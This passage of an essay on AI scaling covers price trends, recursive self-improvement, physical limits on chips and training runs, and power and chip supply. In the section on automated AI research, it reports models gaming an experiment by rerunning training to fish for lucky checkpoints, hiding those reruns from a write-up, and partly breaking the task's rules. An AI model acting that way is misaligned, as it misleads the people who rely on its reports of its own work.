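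Other estimates range from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites these figures from two earlier studies, one by Cottier and colleagues and one by Erol and colleagues. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models.

| Study | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Price per token at a fixed level of performance | 10- to 1,000-fold |
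| Erol and colleagues | Cost of a correct answer on two mathematics tests | 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | None, recently |

Zhu finds that the price per task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The gap between 13-fold and 2.1-fold is probably largely because Roodman and Bye track only the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. Zhu's result is also fragile, because leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data moves the index by about as much as a 1.6-fold change in price each year, even though it hardly changes the ranking of the models. The direction of the trend for fixed scores is clear, but the exact figure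 of 13 deserves little weight.

Falling prices show that the computation an ability needs is not fixed, but they track scores that some model has already reached, so they don't show that the next ability will be affordable. Labs often make small models good by training them on the output of large ones, which someone must first have paid for. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home GPU are a year or less behind the frontier. Meanwhile, the frontier is getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Cheaper answers still help at the frontier, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate vast numbers of attempts.

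### When one route slows, labs take another

In late 2024, Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and sceptics said that deep learning was hitting a wall. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, replied that pretraining was only one stage of building a model. Reinforcement learning was already improving models' reasoning, and OpenAI's o1 did better the longer it worked on an answer. The two methods help each other, because a model that thinks for longer finds more correct answers, and developers can then train it on those answers.

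The reply has held up well. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek debrief 128 days later*, DeepSeek's R1 improved in many areas, especially programming, as the lab kept scaling reinforcement learning after the model's release. METR's time horizon kept growing while OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling slowly, and that slowdown turned out to be temporary.

However, scaling up a new route adds little to a lab's total computation only while the route is small. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total, increasing it a hundredfold only doubles the total, but the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The argument works over a decade only if labs keep finding new routes.

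One reason to expect labs to find alternatives to scaling is that they haven't had to look very hard. While scaling works, a lab gains more by putting its researchers and chips into the next large model than by testing ideas that might replace scaling. If scaling stopped working, every lab would have a reason to start searching at the same time, with far more researchers and computation than the field had when it developed the transformer. This is a good argument against a permanent halt, but a weaker one against a slowdown of several years, because nobody knows how long the search would take, and a lab whose revenue had stopped growing might not be able to pay for it.

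A limit on language models also might not apply to other kinds of AI. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that superintelligence will come from a different kind of system, which it calls brain-like AGI, and that language models won't scale to superintelligence. It guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree. Someone who shares its view could expect the present approach to stall and AI to advance very quickly later. But a forecast of continued acceleration over the next few years would be wrong if progress stalled first, even if a breakthrough followed.

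### Whether AI will find the remaining gains itself

AI systems could also search for software improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do all of AI research, companies will soon be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Better software needs no new factories, so progress could be very fast even if chips stopped improving. More efficient software would also let the same chips run more researchers, who would improve the software further. Diminishing returns would slow this loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

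Whether the loop sustains itself depends on its strength. Suppose an improvement of size g speeds up research enough to bring a further improvement of size s × g, which brings another of s² × g, and so on. If s is below one, the total is

$$g(1 + s + s^2 + \dots) = \frac{g}{1-s}$$

If s is one or more, the total grows without limit. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simplified version, s would be between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 10% improvement would grow to between 11% and 12.5%. Naam calls his calibration tentative and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

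Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, where he says token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If this relation followed a power law, doubling token use would increase the number of experiments by about 7%. The comparison may understate the benefit, since chips limit how many experiments a company can run, and researchers may have used the tokens to choose better ones. Naam also says that, according to Anthropic, more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace. If so, some of AI's help offsets the growing difficulty of the work.

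Running more agents may not solve this. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running agents in parallel speeds up work on many problems but does much less to make harder problems solvable, and that this second gain may level off entirely. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that adding agents and computation brings more repetition and wasted effort. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, may be a counterexample, since many people attribute it to a large swarm of agents. But we can't tell how much the swarm added without seeing what a single agent could do with the same number of tokens.

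The time each generation of AI takes also matters. If successive generations took a year, six months, three months and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. If every generation took at least a month, because a training run takes that long, at most 24 would fit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that, so a minimum generation time rules out only the most extreme outcome.

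### What automated research has achieved so far

The models did badly in the most direct test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training technique that would match one from a recent human paper they hadn't seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method slowed training and partly broke the rules. The part that kept to the rules achieved 15% at equal running time and seems to have been copied from existing methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

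Both models also misreported their work. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up left them out. If people have to check every result, automated research saves much less time than expected from the number of experiments.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did not fully match it either, which suggests that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. But this is only one task, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. Owen and Bye chose a published method because it had worked, while many human attempts of the same size presumably fail and go unpublished. A fairer comparison would also give human researchers the same budget and starting point.

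Models do better on the ordinary work of a research organisation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models attempt tasks such as planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people's work. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. In a November test, Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%, but it did none of the tasks as well as Epoch expects its employees to.

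Evidence from inside a lab is more favourable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that AI is already speeding up the company's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

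The size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

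METR's result still counts against Naam's statement in September that there were no signs of acceleration. It doesn't refute his estimate of the loop's strength, because Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year at the same time. A self-sustaining loop would keep up the pace without that growth, and nobody has yet observed one.

AI's speedup of AI research could make up for stagnant chips even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. If the pace of research has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, research would run at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Applied to algorithms, that would turn a threefold yearly gain into about a sixfold one. Computation has become cheaper by a factor of only 1.5 a year, so the extra factor of two would make effective compute per dollar grow faster than before even if Dettmers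 were right that hardware gains are over. If the pace has instead risen 1.4-fold, as METR estimates, the extra factor is also about 1.4 and would nearly replace the lost hardware gains. At the bottom of METR's range, the extra factor is less than 1.1, and stagnant chips would slow progress noticeably.

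## How much more computation physics allows

Dettmers and Fu disagree about how much more computation chips can deliver. Physics can settle part of the disagreement, because it sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, a much higher minimum for computing with ordinary transistors, and a limit on how many chips can usefully share one training run.

### From the Landauer bound to a working chip

A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves only one possibility. The lost entropy, k ln 2, has to pass into the surroundings as heat, which at temperature T takes at least

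$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, a warm room, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Landauer bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

An H100 performs up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 250 million times the bound for erasing one bit. A fairer comparison counts all the bits an operation erases. A multiplication takes in two 16-bit numbers and returns one, so an ordinary circuit erases at least 16 bits, which reduces the ratio to about 15 million. The ratio is higher in real use because GPUs account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and much of their arithmetic capacity goes unused.

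Ordinary transistors can't close most of this gap, partly because thermal noise would flip bits stored with so little energy. The chance that noise pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half at the Landauer bound. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock of 1.83 gigahertz. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each tick, the chip makes about 10²⁴ switches a day, and keeping errors to about one a day takes a barrier of around 55 kT, or 80 times the bound. An ordinary transistor loses that energy as heat each time it discharges. Every operation also needs many transistors, and the wires between them have to be charged too.

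### The ceiling for ordinary transistors

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far these losses can fall. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all processors. They considered three losses: switching the transistors, charging the wires, and the current that leaks through transistors when nothing is happening. Leakage turned out to be negligible. At the rate of some older transistor designs, an H100 would leak 520 watts, but newer designs bring that down to about a hundredth of a watt. The energy per operation is then

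$$E = Q N_T + C L N V^2$$

where Q is the energy lost per switch and N_T the number of transistors that switch. In the second term, C is the wires' capacitance per metre, L their average length, N the number charged and V the voltage.

Transistor count, wire capacitance and voltage each have a lower limit. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in any one operation. Real chips have far more overhead. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per clock tick. The capacitance of a metre of wire has barely changed in 15 years. Voltage matters most because the energy used in the wires is proportional to its square, so cutting it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce that energy by a factor of 49. But at room temperature, a 60-millivolt change can alter a transistor's current by a factor of ten at most. At the theoretical minimum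 of 36 millivolts, a transistor would carry only four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

Ho and colleagues drew random values for each quantity from a range and estimated a ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. They assume that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, which puts the ceiling for 16-bit operations at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times.

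The squared rule is doubtful for real chips, where going from 16 bits to 4 has cut the energy per operation by much less than a factor of 16. Nvidia's specifications for the GB300, a 2025 GPU, imply about 1.1 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, which is 440 times below the ceiling. By that comparison, the room for improvement is more than 207-fold.

More importantly, the estimate may overstate the practical gain, because it includes the short wires inside arithmetic units but leaves out main memory. Ho and colleagues themselves put memory access at about 5 picojoules per bit. At that rate, fetching one 4-bit number would take as much energy as 90,000 operations at the ceiling. On an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, a fetch takes as much energy as about 110 operations. A 200-fold gain in arithmetic would therefore help most programs little unless memory improved nearly as much. This is also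 Dettmers's point about data movement.

Newer chips have achieved little of the possible 207-fold gain in energy efficiency, which is equivalent to 7.7 doublings. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency in leading chips had doubled every two years. From the H100's release in 2022, that pace could continue until about 2038. An older analysis of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, found a doubling only every three years, which could continue until about 2045. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured a 32% gain for the B200, less than either trend would suggest. Nvidia's specifications imply a gain of only about 50% for the version in its large racks. Either gain is about half a doubling.

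### Why a training run can't be split forever

Even if chips stopped improving, a lab could buy more of them. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) asked how large a training run can get before adding chips is no longer worthwhile, if the run must finish in three months.

Every way of splitting a training run across chips moves data between them. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch, the set of examples behind one adjustment of the parameters. The groups then combine their results, and each receives about two numbers per parameter however few examples it processed. In tensor parallelism, chips divide up the tables of numbers, and the smaller each chip's block, the more data it exchanges per operation. Pipeline parallelism assigns layers to different chips, so some chips wait for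 others. With ten stages and a batch cut into ten pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle 47% of the time. Better schedules remove the waiting, but they need still smaller pieces, which strain each chip's memory bandwidth.

Larger batches would give every chip more to do between exchanges. The trouble is that averaging over more examples helps less and less. A common approximation for the improvement from one step is

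$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + b_{\text{noise}}/b}$$

where b is the batch size and b_noise depends on the model. When the two are equal, a step achieves half the greatest possible improvement. Doubling the batch after that raises it only to two thirds.

As a result, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation on H100s drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain in training runs larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. More chips still help beyond that point, and in the regime they describe, ten times as many would do roughly five times as much useful work.

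Delay sets a harder limit. Signals take time to pass between chips, and even a tiny multiplication takes a few microseconds to start. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication and its exchange. A model with 100 blocks needs 400 of these in sequence per step, which takes 3.6 milliseconds, and adding chips cannot shorten that. A three-month run therefore has time for about 2.2 billion steps. At four million tokens per step, that is 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model of 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest run that could finish in that time would use about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

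Both limits depend on hardware and methods that could change.

| Assumption | Training compute at which utilisation falls |
|---|---|
| H100s with their standard network | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Every chip joined by links as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both of these improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Standard network, but usable batches grow much faster with model size | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

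The last row is based on a trend that DeepSeek reported for its own models, a trend Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. The row shows how much the answer depends on a question about training that few people have studied. The calculation is also optimistic in some ways, since it ignores chip failures, which become routine in very large clusters.

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Labs rarely publish their training compute, so the first threshold is somewhere between 4 and 40 times the size of the largest run, or roughly one to two years away at the same growth rate. The latency wall is five to seven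 years away at that rate, but money would probably become the limit first. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

The first threshold is close enough to matter, but newer hardware has moved it. The equations of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph imply that, when the parameters sit in main memory,

$$\text{threshold} \propto \frac{B_{\text{network}}^4 \, B_{\text{memory}}^2}{C^4}$$

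where the Bs are bandwidths and C is arithmetic speed. Faster arithmetic with the same bandwidth therefore lowers the threshold sharply. It did fall from the A100 to the H100, because arithmetic speed more than tripled while both bandwidths only about doubled. Nvidia's later racks connect 72 GPUs with fast links, up from eight, which should raise it again, though probably not as far as the table's third row. A longer run also helps, because the limit grows with the square of the time allowed. But labs have already used some of that option. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks this source could dry up after 2027.

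Much of today's reinforcement learning avoids this problem because separate groups of chips can generate attempts at tasks with little communication. Only the updates to the model need tight coordination. The thresholds therefore apply best to pretraining, and a lab could keep raising its total computation even after pretraining runs became inefficient.

### Room beyond today's chips

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, gives the largest published estimate. It cites Ho and colleagues for about two orders of magnitude of improvement in chips, and estimates about six if chips approached the Landauer bound. The second figure assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with roughly 10¹³ today. Ordinary transistors can't provide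 the four orders of magnitude between the two estimates, so the larger one depends on a technology that nobody has built at scale. Reversible circuits, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle go further.

Forethought adds about 12 orders of magnitude for software. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, which is five orders of magnitude more. It then adds another four to ten because people spend little of their time on focused study and evolution didn't optimise brains for learning alone, but this range is little more than a judgement. The GPT-6 guess now looks too high. OpenAI has released the model without publishing its training compute, but the trend for the largest training runs gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which reduces the five orders of magnitude to less than four.

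Forethought estimates that the number of chips could grow by five orders of magnitude using energy on Earth, and by nine more if solar panels in space captured all of the sun's output. The estimate for Earth assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity can rise a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3%. Some of that increase has already happened, since AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2025, close to 1% of average world consumption if they ran at full load. These limits have little effect on a forecast for the next few years, which depends more on the growth rate. At 40% a year, even two orders of magnitude would take about 14 years.

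New technology could raise the rate, for example by stacking memory on processors. Optical links would help over longer distances, because they use most of their energy converting the signal at each end and don't have to charge a wire along its whole length. If they gave a whole cluster the bandwidth of a single server, they would also raise the first limit on training runs. Ho and colleagues left both optical links and computing inside memory out of their estimate.

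A more radical option is to give up programmability. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the HC1, a chip from the startup Taalas with an 8-billion-parameter language model built permanently into its circuits. It produces about 10,000 tokens per second for each user, which is roughly ten times as fast as GPUs running the same model, and uses about a tenth of the power. This is strong evidence that much of the energy GPUs spend fetching parameters is avoidable. Another group predicts a thousandfold efficiency gain from encoding parameters in a chip's metal wiring, but that figure comes from a design study.

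With its parameters fixed, the HC1 still needs a key-value cache, and it can't train a model or switch to a better one. Frontier models have around a hundred times as many parameters as the HC1's model, and labs replace them about once a year. Wright and colleagues argue that a new chip each year could keep up. They also propose non-digital devices, such as a block of structured glass that processes light as it passes through, and suggest that such devices might hold 10¹⁵ parameters or more. These are rough calculations. Programmable chips that compute inside analogue memory have so far stored fewer than 10⁸ parameters.

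### Dettmers's claims against the data

Dettmers wrote that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" apart from one-off features. Epoch AI has since measured performance per dollar from 2023 to 2025, using estimated sale prices in constant dollars. To compare number formats fairly, it multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format, so halving the bits and doubling the speed counts as no gain. By this measure, performance per dollar rose 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. An analysis in Longterm Wiki found a doubling every 2.1 years from 2010 to 2023, or 39% a year, so there is no sign of a slowdown.

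| Chip and date of purchase | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, early 2023 | 0.63 |
| Nvidia H100, early 2023 | 0.80 |
| Nvidia GB200, late 2025 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300, late 2025 | 2.33 |
| Google TPU v6e, late 2025 | 5.88 |

The Google figure is based on what the company itself pays for its chip, without the large margin that Nvidia's customers pay, so it mostly shows how much of a GPU's price is profit. If that margin fell, computation could become cheaper without any technical progress.

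Number formats still account for part of the gain. The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 8 or 16 bits, and its advantage comes from 4-bit arithmetic that is 50% faster. Counting it at its 8-bit speed lowers its score from 2.33 to about 1.55. It also lowers the rise in average performance per dollar between early 2023 and late 2025 from about 2.5-fold to 2.1-fold, or from roughly 40% a year to 31%. (These rates compare only the first and last quarters, which is why the higher one is below Epoch AI's fitted 49%.)

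The A100, from 2020, is a stricter baseline because it already had 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory. In 16-bit arithmetic, the GB200 offers about 2.8 times as much peak speed per dollar as the A100, a gain of roughly 25% a year. That is much slower than the headline rate, but it shows that speed per dollar clearly did not peak in 2018.

Peak speed overstates the improvement in new chips, though. The GB200 has about 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit peak speed and 1.76 times its performance per dollar, so it costs about 1.4 times as much. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured training speeds on the closely related B200 that were 1.55 and 1.85 times the H200's. If the price ratio between those two chips is similar, the gain per dollar would be only 10% to 30%, which is the best evidence for Dettmers's side.

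Early tests may understate what a chip can do once programmers have learned to use it. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*, Nvidia's training speed on the GB300 rose from 1,088 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per GPU between November 2025 and June 2026, without new hardware. DeepSeek's V3 training run averaged about 340 trillion on Nvidia's previous generation of chips. The nearly fivefold difference exaggerates the improvement, because Nvidia tuned a benchmark while DeepSeek was running a full production job on chips with restricted links. Even so, the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that hardware stopped improving in 2018.

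His claim that the last significant generation of GPUs has already arrived is still open, because Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025, before the chips that would test it. Even a flat year or two would be weak evidence for it, because growth in that series is uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the new generation. Google's chips, which are not GPUs, kept improving in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of them rose about 65% in one quarter while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful.

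Dettmers expected rack-level improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027. They hadn't by November 2026. Epoch AI has built an index that compares how well chips run trained models, based on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. On that index, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as much work. Some of that gain came from better memory on individual chips. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* advertises a much larger gain, "up to 25x performance per watt" for GB300 racks over the H100's generation. That figure is a best case for text generation and shouldn't be put in a trend line with independent measurements.

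Dettmers also claimed in December 2025 that scaling had one year left, maybe two, because further improvements would become "physically infeasible". One of those years has passed, and the largest runs are still below even the threshold where adding H100s becomes inefficient. They could reach it by the end of 2027 or soon after, so Dettmers may be roughly right about when scaling gets harder. But a lab can keep scaling past the threshold by paying more for each useful FLOP. If scaling stops by 2027, the cause will almost certainly be a shortage of money, power or chips.

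## When power, chips, data and money would stop the growth

A larger training run needs more electricity, chips, text and money. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how large a run the first three would allow. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run would grow from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

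For each resource, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030, the share that one company could put into a single training run, and how many FLOP that share would allow. For power, it started from utilities' forecasts, which implied American data centres could grow from about 40 gigawatts of capacity to 90. Non-AI services would use 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company held a third of that and used 80% of its share for training, it would have about 8 gigawatts for one run.

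| Constraint | Largest training run possible in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI found that power was the tightest constraint, followed by chips, but concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible. It did not say whether anyone would pay for one, since the chips and buildings would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

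Training compute has since grown faster than fourfold a year. If it keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 and pass 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029.

### Electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of power for AI now looks too low. It expected AI data centres in the United States to have 30 gigawatts in 2030. AI data centres worldwide already had that much by the end of 2025, and most of the large sites Epoch AI tracks are American.

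The largest single AI data center is Amazon's New Carlisle site, which runs Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts. Cooling and other losses raise the total to about 1,240 megawatts, compared with the 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average.

The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, but the sites now under construction imply slower growth. The biggest, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which would mean growth of only about 1.7-fold a year. A larger site could still appear, because builders take the largest ones from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A forum post, *Since the end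 of (very weak) training scaling laws*, also predicts a slowdown, with training systems of 2 gigawatts in 2028 instead of the 5 gigawatts that the trend since 2022 would give.

A training run can be split across several sites. In Epoch AI's 2024 calculation, sites on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre would lose 110 milliseconds to signal delay each time they combined their results. That still allows 240 million updates in 300 days, which is plenty. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. With a single 2024-era switch at each site, each exchange of results for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, which would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But labs can install many switches in parallel, and these cost little compared with the chips.

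Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips that use it. In 2024, a gas plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt of capacity, while the H100s that a kilowatt could power cost about $17,000. Labs can therefore outbid most other customers for electricity, but money doesn't remove every delay. New transmission lines took about ten years, the wait to connect a new power plant to the American grid averaged five years, and transformers took up to two years to arrive. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, so a company can save time by building its own plant beside the data centre.

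Local opposition has become a more serious obstacle since then. In November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ruddock (2026) counts 13 states rather than 10 in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, and describes ten Ohio cities and villages that wrote restrictions into their charters, several with more than 70% of the vote.

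A ban in an Ohio village mostly moves a project somewhere else. A statewide pause would matter more, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for one. The governor-elect of Texas had urged her opponent to halt projects until the legislature could pass restrictions. Texas matters most of the three, because companies chose it for its abundant gas and light regulation, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Moving abroad would be difficult at this scale, because AI's 30 gigawatts would take about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. None of these governors has yet imposed a pause, and politicians often do less in office than they promised in their campaigns.

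### When one run would need a tenth of American capacity

The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so a tenth is 120. Suppose that one run uses all of New Carlisle's 1.24 gigawatts today. Training compute grows fivefold a year, and chips do about 40% more computation per joule each year. If runs don't get longer, the power for the largest run after t years is

$$P(t) = 1.24 \times \left(\frac{5}{1.4}\right)^t \text{ gigawatts}$$

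This reaches 120 gigawatts after 3.6 years, in mid-2030. If training compute took twice as long to double, growing 2.2-fold a year, the date would move to 2036.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in power | One run needs 120 gigawatts in |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows fivefold a year | 3.6-fold | 2030 |
| The single-site power record keeps its pace | 2.3-fold | 2032 |
| Training compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.8-fold | 2034 |
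| Training compute grows at half its present rate | 1.6-fold | 2036 |

The starting point is a high estimate because, as Epoch AI warns, a site can run many jobs at once. If the largest run uses only half of New Carlisle, the first date is about six months later and the last about 18 months later.

The 2030 date is very unlikely to be right, because growth would have to slow before then. To reach 120 gigawatts on the fastest path, the run would need 86 gigawatts of new power in the final year. During its gas boom of 2000 to 2010, the United States added about 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year. The fastest path would need more than that for a single run by about mid-2029. A constant draw of 120 gigawatts would use a quarter as much electricity as the country generated in 2023.

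Cost would be a problem even sooner. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, so 120 gigawatts of similar sites would cost about $3.4 trillion. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $600 billion to $700 billion on capital investments in 2026. At that rate, this run would require about five years of their combined investment.

The slowest path is easier to believe. On that path, a training run would draw about 8 gigawatts at the end of 2030. That is in the middle of the 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast for that year, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. The path's growth of 1.6 times a year is also close to the pace of the sites under construction.

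### Chips

In 2024, the bottlenecks in making AI chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, was expanding its packaging capacity from about 15,000 silicon wafers a month to about 35,000 within a year, and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would make until 2026. The processors were less of a problem, because that year's two million H100 processors used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for chips of their generation.

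Epoch AI expected the number of GPUs to grow by 30% to 100% a year and the speed of each by 44%. Together, these would make the computing power of new chips grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If chips did get 44% faster each year, factories made about 74% more of them each year, so packaging and memory have kept up better than you would expect from TSMC's plan alone.

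Chip supply doesn't rule out the 2024 forecast of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run, which would need about 20 million H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google chips with the computing power of two million H100s. Ten quarters at that rate would be enough, and Nvidia sells many more. But Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing faster than the world's capacity to generate them, so labs have to divide scarce chips between serving customers and training.

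The leading labs have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once their share is large, their growth will depend on total production. If the three labs' compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double each year, from a quarter in 2025 to all of it in 2027. It should take longer than that, because some of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs and from moving chips between uses. Once the labs can no longer increase their share, 2.5-fold growth is a more reasonable expectation than fivefold unless chip production speeds up.

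### Text

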